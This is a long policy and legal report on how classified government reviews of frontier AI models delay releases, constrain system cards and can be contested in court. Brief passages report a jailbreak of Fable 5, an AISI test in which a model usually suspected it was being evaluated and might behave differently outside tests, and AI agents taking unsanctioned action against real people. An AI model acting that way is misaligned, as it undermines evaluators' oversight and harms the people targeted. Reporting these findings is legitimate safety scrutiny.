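- Agree on the headings of the summary and on what cleared engineers may tell their colleagues.
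- Name one official in each agency who can approve the summary, and a deputy.

Nobody can mark a finding before it exists or repair a fault before it is discovered. But testers can draft the summary while they are still testing and show officials the wording as they go. A developer that has made all these preparations and still waits a week for a signature has good reason to complain about the agency, but one that hasn't applied for any clearances is partly responsible for the delay.

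### Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

As far as is publicly known, neither of the two best-documented disruptions of 2026 was a delay in a classified review. Anthropic had already released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, so in its case the government interrupted access to existing products.

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they were. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it was withdrawn.

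Export control was the legal cause of the suspension. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* called it the first known use of those powers in this way. The underlying reason was a safety concern about a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had reported. Americans lost access because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users, and it's hard to see what else the company could have done that evening.

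Much of the 19 days seems to have been spent examining Amazon's report, building a new classifier and letting CAISI test it. *Fable's Return and Fallout* mentions a letter of 26 June in which Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that weeks of negotiations had produced "significant progress". Secrecy may have added a little time at the start, since the government's letter did not explain its concern. But by the time Anthropic published its statement later that day, it had read what it believed to be the underlying report, which nobody has said was classified.

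The government had also examined Fable 5 before its launch. Anthropic wrote that American officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards in the weeks before release. There is no report that this work delayed the release. Despite this testing, the government acted against the company three days after launch, using evidence from someone else.

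### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's case is closer to a delayed release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, one led by the National Cyber Director and the other responsible for science and technology policy, had asked the company to release its next model first to a small set of government-approved partners. The article described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

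The next day OpenAI gave about 20 companies access to GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

The restricted stage lasted 13 days, but the request may have delayed public release by less than that. Axios reported that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, though it had not expected the government to approve each customer. However, OpenAI had also previewed the model to the government for about a month before the restricted launch. Including the previews, officials had roughly six weeks, longer than the 30 days in the order, though the previews may have given them much less than full access.

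The stated reasons were that officials were worried about security and were still building their system for testing new models. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reported that officials wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hostile users got the model. Quartz (2026) added that the model's coding and biology abilities had drawn attention, as well as its cyber skills. OpenAI judged that the most powerful version did not reach the "critical" level on the company's risk scale and was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks.

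A White House official told Axios that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", which would make the delay OpenAI's own choice. But OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* states that the company began with a limited preview at the government's request and did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default". The official's description may be legally correct, but OpenAI would not have chosen this launch without the request. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that Lutnick had also written that his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, which suggests that approval may have been necessary.

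Classification is the hardest cause to assess. The classified benchmark was not due until August, so the formal process can't explain a delay in June. CAISI could have done some of its tests in a classified setting under its existing agreements. Nobody has said whether it did, or whether that slowed the tests. OpenAI's staff may have gone to Washington because they could discuss the findings only in a secure room, or because talking in person was easier.

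### Reviews since August

There is even less evidence about the framework that officials completed in August. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, but no public record shows whether the government reviewed them under the new rules or how long any review took. VandeHei reported in December that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, which suggests that some reviews have had serious consequences, but the start and finish dates of those reviews are not public.

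There appears to be no public case in which a developer is known to have finished the new review within 30 days or to have overrun. Companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet about a delay and may need the same officials' goodwill for their next model, so the lack of public cases is not evidence that the process is working well. Nor is it evidence that classification is holding models back, since a release can slip for many other reasons, including faults the developer found itself.

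A simple log of each review would answer much of the question. It would record when:

- the developer asked for a review, and when the agency accepted the request;
- the model was ready for testing on the right network;
- the tests began and ended;
- the report went for classification review and came back;
- each agency received the draft summary and approved it;
- an engineer without a clearance first received something usable;
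- the corrected model arrived, and when the retest ended.

The log should also include the reason for each wait. Classification adds the days spent looking for a cleared official, but usually not the days a developer spends repairing a broken connection. When CAISI and the NSA test the same model for similar weaknesses, officials could compare the unclassified and classified timetables, though they would have to allow for differences in the tests.

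Agencies could publish the typical length of each step once a year without naming a model or revealing a score. Because so few developers take part, outsiders might guess whose review took longest, so agencies may need to combine several years or give ranges. The full log could go to an inspector general or to GAO, which found that official statistics on security clearances left out some of the time at the start of the process. A log that began only when an agency accepted the model would have the same gap, because a developer could wait weeks for a designation before then.

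## Publishing about a model when some findings are secret

Developers usually publish a system card on the day they release a model, describing what they tested, what they found and which safeguards they added. Large developers also publish a framework, a standing document on the risks they test for and how they respond to each one. Companies began publishing these documents voluntarily and still choose most of the contents, but several laws now require parts of them. After a classified review, a developer may have to make a public statement about a risk while keeping secret some of what it knows about that risk.

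### Publication duties and their exceptions

California's *SB 53* has been in force since January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) explains that every developer of such a model must publish a short transparency report with each release. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can contain all of this. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues explain in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes such as expert help with a biological weapon.

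New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes nearly the same duties. European law and securities law add others.

| Rule | What the public gets | Provision on secrets |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A framework from large developers, and a report on each new model | The developer may redact what is necessary to protect US national security or comply with federal law (section 22757.12(f)) |
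| New York's RAISE Act | The same | The same (section 1421(5)) |
| EU AI Act | A summary of training data; most test results go only to regulators | Regulators must protect national security interests and classified information (Article 78) |
| US securities law | Company filings that describe material risks | Filings must not contain classified information; a statement from the agency takes its place (Rule 0-6) |

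Under the state laws, a developer that redacts something must describe "the character and justification" of the redaction as far as the reasons for redacting allow. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years. This is awkward when a result is classified, because the company can't store a Secret paragraph on an ordinary server, and the people who write the system card may never have seen it. The company could keep the full version in an approved facility, or ask the agency to hold it and provide a reference number. It is unclear under either law whether the agency's copy would meet the requirement.

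Often the developer will have nothing to redact, because the laws require summaries of assessments it conducted under its own framework, and an NSA test is not normally one of those. But if the framework relies on government testers for a particular risk, as it might for nuclear weapons, the requirement probably covers their results. The developer would then have to redact them and explain why.

Both states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and this rule is harder to satisfy. Suppose a company's own tests find that its safeguards work, but its cleared security chief learns in a briefing that they don't. The employees who write the system card believe it is accurate, yet a court might treat the company as knowing what its security chief knows. The laws exempt statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. That exemption should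 protect a company that limits its claims to its own tests, but it may not protect one that makes a general claim of safety. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The redaction clauses cover only documents that a developer publishes. Both states also require confidential reports, such as New York's quarterly summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models. California exempts incident reports from its public records laws, as Kumayama and colleagues note, but the exemption does not entitle a state official to read classified information. The developer should omit the classified part and tell the state that federal law requires the omission. Federal law prevails over conflicting state law, so the developer would probably win any dispute. The states could avoid such disputes by extending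 the redaction clauses to these reports. California already limits its own officials in this way. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the state's annual summary of incidents must omit anything that would compromise national security.

Auditors could face the same difficulty. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would give licensed private auditors access to a large developer's unredacted material, though the developer could restrict access to protect its trade secrets. The audit report would have to state any limits on the assessment, including any classified findings the auditor was not cleared to read.

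### European regulators and investors

Under the EU AI Act, most test results go to regulators instead of the public. Developers that sign the accompanying code of practice also agree to publish summaries of their safety reports when needed to assess or reduce serious risks. They may remove details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

Article 78 of the Act governs what European officials do with secrets they already hold, but it does not permit an American developer to send them one. Only the US government can decide to share an NSA finding with the European Commission, even if the Commission would protect it. The Act appears to contain no general exemption for a company bound by another country's secrecy law, so a developer could face conflicting legal demands. The developer should supply its own results in full, explain that American law prevents it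 from supplying the rest, and ask the agency that holds the finding to deal with the Commission directly.

In the United States, Rule 0-6 of the Securities and Exchange Commission bars companies from putting classified information in their filings. The company files a statement from the responsible agency that the information is classified or that its classification is still being decided. The rule covers only filings, and an executive can still mislead investors on a conference call. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a half-truth can breach the main ban on misleading statements but pure silence does not. A listed developer can therefore leave out a bad classified test result, but it should not tell investors that no tester has raised concerns. Employees who know the result should not trade the company's shares.

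### Wording a system card around a secret result

Suppose again that the NSA's testers find a model writing exploits despite its safeguards. The developer's own tests found no such problem, and its uncleared staff draft this sentence for the system card:

> Extensive testing, including by the US government, found no serious weakness in the model's safeguards.

The cleared staff know the sentence is false. The company could replace it with this:

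> Our own tests found no serious weakness in the model's safeguards. The US government also tested the model, but we have left its findings out of this card to protect national security.

Before publishing the second version, the developer must check that the fact of the test is not itself classified. It should also use the same wording in every system card, whatever the government found. If it mentioned secret findings only after a bad result, competitors would soon learn that the wording indicated one. For the same reason, the agency should not let developers publicize good results while bad ones stay secret, because readers could then infer a bad result from a developer's silence.

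Cleared staff can also hint at a secret finding through their edits to the draft. If a security chief strikes out only one confident sentence about exploits, everyone who sees the draft can guess why. It is safer to agree on the wording with the agency before testing starts, when nobody knows the result.

Even the careful version could mislead readers if the fault is serious, since it reports the company's good result and omits the government's bad one. The best solution is to fix the fault before release. If the company's engineers have reproduced the fault using an unclassified summary from the agency, the company has its own result, which it can generally publish. The system card can then describe the fault and the repair without mentioning the government's test.

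### The halt to CAISI's reports

CAISI had been the public's main official source of information about what leading models could do. In 2024, under its earlier name, it published the results of tests it ran with its British counterpart on an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. It later evaluated Chinese models, including several from DeepSeek in September 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026.

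On 9 June, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The officials were increasingly worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing its findings inside the government.

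The White House neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort, with numerous agencies contributing to its success".

Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the President's science adviser on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that its reports helped American companies avoid unsafe Chinese models and gave other researchers results to build on. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Secretary to justify the reported block. He also complained that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models omitted findings on censorship and propaganda, although the administration's AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study both and publish where appropriate.

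In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI.

CAISI has published some work since the reported instruction, so "stopped publishing" is too broad. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on 17 July, less than six weeks after the instruction, and a report on another Chinese model, Kimi K3, followed on 23 July. NIST has since listed an item on GLM-5.3, guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much models help their users, open for comment until February 2027. The model assessments it has listed since June all concern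 Chinese models. The halt probably never applied to those assessments, though it may instead have been brief.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also includes results for American models. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated network attack on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. The testers had switched off the closed American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Officials are therefore still willing to publish some hacking scores for American models, at least as a comparison with China. This weakens any argument that publishing such scores is dangerous in itself. However, a detailed report on an unreleased model would give attackers more information than an average score does, so CAISI might not be able to publish everything safely.

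NIST's July evaluation platform, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, does not fill the gap because none of its first three tasks measures whether a model can break into a computer network. The tasks are image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The platform may improve scientific testing, but a different part of the agency, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, runs it.

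### What the British institute publishes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many of the same companies' models and publishes more about them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports on AISI's tests of a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. This is awkward for the developer because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently outside tests.

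AISI also publishes comparisons that help people judge the whole field. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) describes AISI's first public analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity. The analysis found that the gap had shrunk during the year. AISI has even published an incident report on its own testing, during which AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

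AISI's record is evidence that a government can test models for dangerous capabilities and publish useful findings without giving attackers instructions. But Britain has official secrets too, and AISI chooses which results to release. It also has a reason not to embarrass developers too badly, because it needs early access to their models. According to ABC News, CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

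A developer that wants an independent public assessment could therefore ask AISI for one. This would work best if the American access agreement expressly allowed it, because the two governments' testers may find the same fault and disagree about publishing it.

### When the government can stop a publication

A developer that wants to publish its own findings has strong constitutional protection against prior restraint, as the Pentagon Papers case shows. However, one judge blocked the *Progressive* article for six months.

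*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) limits schemes that require permission to publish. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The state conceded that they would have approved it, but the Supreme Court still overturned his conviction because the scheme gave him too little protection against delay. Under *Freedman*, a system of film censorship needs three safeguards:

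- The censor must go to court to stop the film and must prove that the law does not protect it.
- Any restraint before the court rules must last only for a short, fixed period.
- The court must decide promptly.

If Congress required developers to submit system cards for approval, a court might well demand similar safeguards. Executive Order 14409 has none, but it doesn't require system cards to be approved.

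*Bernstein v. Department of Justice* applied the same reasoning to software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written, the form that programmers read and write, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein because officials had almost unlimited discretion, an application could wait indefinitely once it reached the President, and applicants had no meaningful access to a court. The full court then withdrew the opinion and agreed to rehear the case. The government relaxed its export rules in 2000, and the rehearing never produced a ruling. A developer can therefore borrow the panel's reasoning but cannot cite the decision as binding law. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment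 protects source code.

The protection is weaker when a company learned the information from the government. In 2014 Twitter wanted to publish exactly how many national security demands for users' data it had received, but the FBI told the company that the figures were classified. In *Twitter v. Garland* (2023), the Ninth Circuit accepted that the restriction limited Twitter's speech about a matter of public concern, but upheld it as narrowly tailored to protect national security. The court also held that *Freedman*'s safeguards did not apply, partly because Twitter had obtained the information through confidential dealings with the government.

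Twitter's lawsuit is probably the closest precedent for a developer that wants to publish an NSA score. Twitter lost even though it had not volunteered for anything. A company that had agreed to confidentiality in return for a test would have a weaker case.

### Staff who have accepted clearances

Employees who sign secrecy agreements give up more of their freedom to publish. In *Snepp v. United States*, a former CIA officer lost his profits from a book. The Supreme Court relied on both his written promise and his position of trust, and held that the CIA could impose reasonable restrictions on employee activities that the First Amendment might otherwise protect.

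An employee's exact duty depends on which agreements they signed. The standard agreement for classified information forbids unauthorised disclosure and requires signers to check with an official if they are unsure whether something is classified, but it does not generally require them to submit every article for review. The separate agreement for sensitive intelligence, which many people working with the NSA would need to sign, does require review of writing that may contain or derive from that intelligence. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), an appeals court held that the government could not use a secrecy agreement to suppress unclassified information or classified information that officials had already made public.

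Consider three people at a developer whose model has failed a classified test:

| Person | What they want to publish | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| An uncleared engineer | A fault found in the company's own tests | Strong protection against a government ban |
| A cleared engineer | The government's finding | No right to publish it without permission |
| A cleared engineer | An independent result on the same subject | Should seek review first, since the agency may claim that the result draws on the briefing |

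The third case is the most likely to delay a release. If the cleared engineer is also the lead author of the system card, the agency may have grounds to review the card, which it otherwise would not. The company should choose other people to write it.

The company may also have agreed by contract to limit what it publishes. A standard clause in Defense Department contracts forbids a contractor to release even unclassified information about the contract without approval, which the contractor must request at least ten business days before it plans to publish. If a developer tests models under such a contract, this clause could delay its system card even when nothing in the card is classified.

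### The encryption discoveries of late 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results, and software had checked the proofs. Three papers supported the security of certain lattice systems, and the fourth reported a new attack. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack did not break the American standards. Because the papers were public, cryptographers could begin checking them at once.

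Two days later, the NSA and two other federal bodies warned of a separate issue, saying that "American SI companies have disclosed discoveries" affecting some encryption now in use. SI stands for super intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) recounts that the three bodies found no immediate and widespread threat in their joint notice, but the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice that day. Both statements can be true, because information that must stay secret for decades needs better protection long before most people are in danger. But without details, a bank or hospital could not tell how worried to be.

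The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency also wanted them to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. The report relied on unnamed sources, and at first neither the NSA nor the companies confirmed or denied it. VandeHei gave a similar account and compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

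The companies had issued their joint statement on 5 December. In it, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that:

- their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models;
- the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed;
- they posed no immediate threat to the public;
- the companies had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when;
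- both companies would move their own systems to the unaffected quantum-resistant standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not disclose which algorithms were affected or exactly when they made the discoveries. They also decided not to publish their methods, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. The statement announced no pause in research. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took it as a strong sign that no sudden collapse of encryption was imminent, but outsiders cannot check this. For example, The Rupture Brief points out that the statement leaves open whether the mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures is affected.

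Nobody has said that the findings are classified, and the ownership condition in Executive Order 13526 would probably prevent the government from classifying them. But a separate criminal law, section 798 of the federal criminal code, punishes anyone who knowingly publishes classified information about government codes to the detriment of the United States. It defines classified information as information that an agency has designated for restricted distribution on national security grounds, and does not mention ownership. Congress probably did not mean this to cover mathematics that a private company discovered, but a cautious lawyer might still advise the company against publishing the findings.

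Even without any legal threat, the companies also had a good reason to keep quiet. Researchers who find a software flaw commonly give its maker time to fix it before they publish the details. Here the fix involves replacing encryption in a vast number of systems, so the secrecy will last much longer.

A request to pause research raises a different legal problem from a ban on publishing. Officials may try to persuade a company, but in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court confirmed that they may not coerce private parties to suppress speech. The public accounts describe a request and mention no threat, but an outsider cannot tell how free the companies felt to refuse. First Amendment protection is also less certain for an experiment than for an article about its results.

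In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publishing them. Under that proposal, researchers could continue their work and ignore the agency's objections. A pause in research would be more restrictive, because it would prevent them from making the discoveries they might publish.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued against slowing the research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She supports careful disclosure, but thinks nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If American companies stopped looking, others could find the same weaknesses, and defenders would have less warning. The joint statement cites her and similarly argues that people come to trust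 an encryption system after it has survived many attempts to break it.

Her argument depends on how a hostile government would most likely learn of a weakness. If its own researchers are close to finding it, pausing the research in America mainly delays defenders. If it would otherwise have to steal the work, a pause leaves less to steal. Theft was reportedly one of the intelligence officials' worries. Tighter security would reduce that risk without stopping the research. The small team that the NSA reportedly proposed could offer some of that security, as long as it was free to continue the work and could warn the people who have to replace the encryption.

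## Contesting a hold that rests on secret evidence

Being free to publish a system card does little to help a developer if officials have asked it to hold back the model and won't explain why. The developer then has four main ways to object, which it would usually try in the order below because each costs more and annoys officials more than the last.

| Remedy | Who can use it | How long it takes | How often it works |
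|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for an unclassified summary | Any developer | No deadline | No public figures |
| Classification challenge and appeal | A cleared person who holds the information | 60 days for a first answer, possibly years on appeal | No figures for AI; the appeal panel has often released old documents |
| Suit under the Administrative Procedure Act | A company harmed by a final agency decision | Weeks for an emergency order, often a year or more for a judgment | Occasionally, if there is a decision to challenge |
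| Due-process claim | A company that the government has deprived of property or liberty | Much the same | More likely to produce evidence than a release |

Only the summary is likely to arrive within a 30-day review.

### Asking for a summary

A developer should ask for both a new summary and the unclassified paragraphs of the existing report, since the agency must already have marked which paragraphs are classified. It should also ask for any refusal in writing, because a record of what the agency decided and when may matter later in court.

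Developers have some leverage from *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury* (2012), in which the Treasury had frozen a charity's assets partly on classified evidence. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the Treasury should have reduced the unfairness where it could, for example by writing an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a clearance read the evidence. But the court left the charity's terrorism designation in place because it thought a summary would not have changed the result. A developer can cite the case when it asks for a summary, but a court probably won't lift a hold just because the agency refused to provide one.

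### Challenging the classification

Executive Order 13526 encourages people who lawfully hold classified information to challenge its classification if they believe in good faith that the classification is wrong. A developer's cleared security chief could therefore challenge the Secret marking on a test result after reading it. The challenge must be in writing, but the chief need only ask why the information is classified. The order forbids retaliation.

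The agency should answer a challenge within 60 days. If it has not answered within 120, the challenger can go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. If the agency refuses the challenge, the challenger can appeal within the agency, then go to the panel if the agency rejects the appeal or takes more than 90 days to answer it. The panel's members come from the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Council staff. The President can change the panel's decisions. The panel has no authority over Restricted Data, which has its own procedure at the Energy Department.

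The panel has fully or partly released most of the documents it has ruled on, which suggests that agencies classify too much. But those were mostly historical records that researchers had asked for, and a month-old NSA test result would be much harder to get released. Some appeals also waited years for a decision.

A developer with no cleared staff can instead request a mandatory declassification review. Anyone can request one by describing a document well enough for the agency to find it, but the agency has a year to decide before the requester can turn to the panel.

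Even if the developer won completely, the information would only become unclassified. The developer could then show its engineers the result or publish it, but officials could still want the model held back.

### Finding a decision to challenge

The Administrative Procedure Act lets a court set aside an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The decision must be final, which under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) means that the agency has completed its decision-making and the decision has legal consequences.

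A voluntary review may never produce a decision that a company can contest, since Executive Order 14409 has no approval step and an official who wants a delay can just ask for one. Taking part may be close to mandatory in practice, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq, but a judge would still ask what legal duty the company would have broken by releasing the model.

The Supreme Court made such suits harder in August 2026, in a case about mail-in ballots. *SCOTUS tosses one of two injunctions against Trump USPS mail-in ballot rules* (2026) reports that the Court dismissed the states' suit 6-3 because the disputed text "neither requires nor forbids anything of anyone outside the executive branch". Similarly, the review section of Executive Order 14409 mostly instructs agencies. A developer that postponed a launch could at least point to lost sales, but the government would reply that the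 company chose to wait.

Suing over delay would be no easier. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that judges can compel an agency to act only when the law requires it to take a specific action. No law requires the NSA to finish a voluntary review.

The developer's best argument is that designating its model as a covered frontier model is itself a final decision. In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), a company could challenge an official finding that its land contained protected waters, even though the finding didn't require anyone to act. But that finding deprived the company of a legal safe harbour, whereas designation carries no penalty under the order. A written refusal to release the model to a particular customer would probably be easier to challenge.

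Even a formal order may be exempt from review under the Administrative Procedure Act. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic was plainly binding, and Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, says in its *Complaint* (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to comply. But Congress has exempted decisions under the main export-control statute from review under the Act. A company can still argue that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A Chinese manufacturer argued that the department had exceeded its powers and lost in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), which suggests that courts will require a very clear breach.

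A developer therefore has reason to ask for any hold in writing, with the official's name, the legal authority and the consequences of refusal. If officials won't supply this, the developer has some evidence that it is free to release the model, though an export-control letter might still follow.

A suit can move quickly when there is a reviewable decision. In January 2021 the Defense Department put Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, on a list of companies linked to China's military. A judge blocked the decision in March, largely because the department had relied on little more than Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and an award to its founder. Two other Chinese companies, Hesai and DJI, lost challenges to similar listings in 2025, after the department had gathered more evidence.

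### *Ralls* and the right to see unclassified evidence

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take property or liberty without due process of law. *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS*, a case about wind farms, is the leading case on what this means for a company facing secret evidence.

Ralls was an American company owned by two Chinese executives of Sany Group, a machinery maker. In March 2012 it bought four small companies with rights to build wind farms in Oregon, where it planned to use Sany's turbines. The sites were in and around restricted airspace at a Navy training range. Ralls told the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, only after completing the deal.

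CFIUS ordered Ralls to stop building and stay off the sites. On 28 September 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the companies. Ralls had made a presentation to CFIUS and answered its questions, but it never saw any of the evidence, even the unclassified parts.

Ralls sued, but a trial judge dismissed the case, reasoning that the company had knowingly taken a risk by buying the projects before seeking approval. In July 2014 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed. By law, courts could not review the President's judgment that the purchase was dangerous, but they could review how the government had treated the company. Ralls had owned the projects under Oregon law since the sale and had not given up its rights by failing to seek approval first.

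The appeals court held that the government must at least tell a company what action it is taking, show the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The government could withhold everything classified. It could also claim executive privilege over some of the unclassified material, and the court left that dispute to the trial judge.

Ralls never got its wind farms back. It settled with the government in late 2015, three years after the President's order, and transferred the projects to another owner. Ralls had won a chance to dispute the government's evidence, but it had not won a finding that the evidence was wrong.

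*Ralls* would be most useful to a developer whose model the government had ordered off the market, because the company would be losing the use of a model it owned and the customers it already had. A ban on releasing a finished model should also count as a deprivation, though the government might argue that the company never had an established right to sell it. A request to wait probably would not count unless the company could prove coercion.

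How much evidence a developer can get under *Ralls* also depends on how the agency marked its report. If a classification guide makes every score, method and finding Secret, the unclassified evidence may be only the test date and the model's name. How carefully the agency marks the report therefore determines what the company can see in court and what its engineers can fix.

### Anthropic's supply-chain cases

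Courts have begun to apply due process to AI developers in Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The company refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March 2026, and that Anthropic learned of it by email the next day.

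Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary ruling for Anthropic on 26 March and a final judgment in its favour on 27 August. MLex's *Trump administration actions against Anthropic 'illegal and baseless,' US judge rules* (2026) quotes her finding that the government had denied Anthropic "the pre-deprivation process required under the Fifth Amendment". She saw a serious risk of error and no urgency that could justify acting before the company could reply. She accepted that officials deserve deference on national security. Some claims failed, according to Law&Crime, because the agencies had done nothing relevant or had taken only interim measures. An agency would no doubt also describe a request for another two weeks of testing from an AI developer as an interim measure.

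On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold a separate exclusion of Claude under a 2018 procurement law. The majority found ample support for the department's view of the risk. Judge Karen Henderson, who had written the *Ralls* opinion, dissented. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

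Both cases concern what the government buys and what its contractors use. The government normally has more freedom there than when it stops a company from selling to everyone else, so a developer facing a general ban should have a better claim than Anthropic had. But the final ruling in California came almost six months after the designation, and the one in Washington nearly seven. Negotiation was faster in the June dispute, when Anthropic got the export controls lifted in 18 days.

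### Evidence that only the judge reads

The government can defend a hold with documents it shows the judge but not the company. A Justice Department security officer delivers them and arranges for their storage. Federal judges do not need clearances, though their clerks do. The company's lawyers usually learn that the government has filed something, and they may get a version with most of the text blacked out. The judge can question the government's lawyers in private and press them to release more.

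Courts have decided cases using classified evidence that one side could not see. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit upheld the revocation of two Saudi pilots' American certificates after reading such evidence. Judges are sometimes reluctant to use it. The government offered classified evidence to support the law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, but the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 without using that evidence. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was pleased it had not, because secret evidence raises obvious constitutional concerns.

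A judge reading a report alone can notice that it contradicts itself or doesn't support the hold, but will find it much harder to notice what the testers left out. In June, Anthropic answered the complaint about Fable 5 by showing that less capable models could do the same things. A judge with only the government's file would have had no reason to make that comparison.

A lawyer with a security clearance could help the developer, but judges generally leave the decision to grant a clearance to the executive branch. The developer can at least give the judge questions to put to the agency, such as whether the testers tried the same tasks on rival models, how many attempts they allowed, and whether the safeguards were on. The developer can write these questions without seeing anything secret, and a judge with no technical training would probably welcome them.

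### The state secrets privilege

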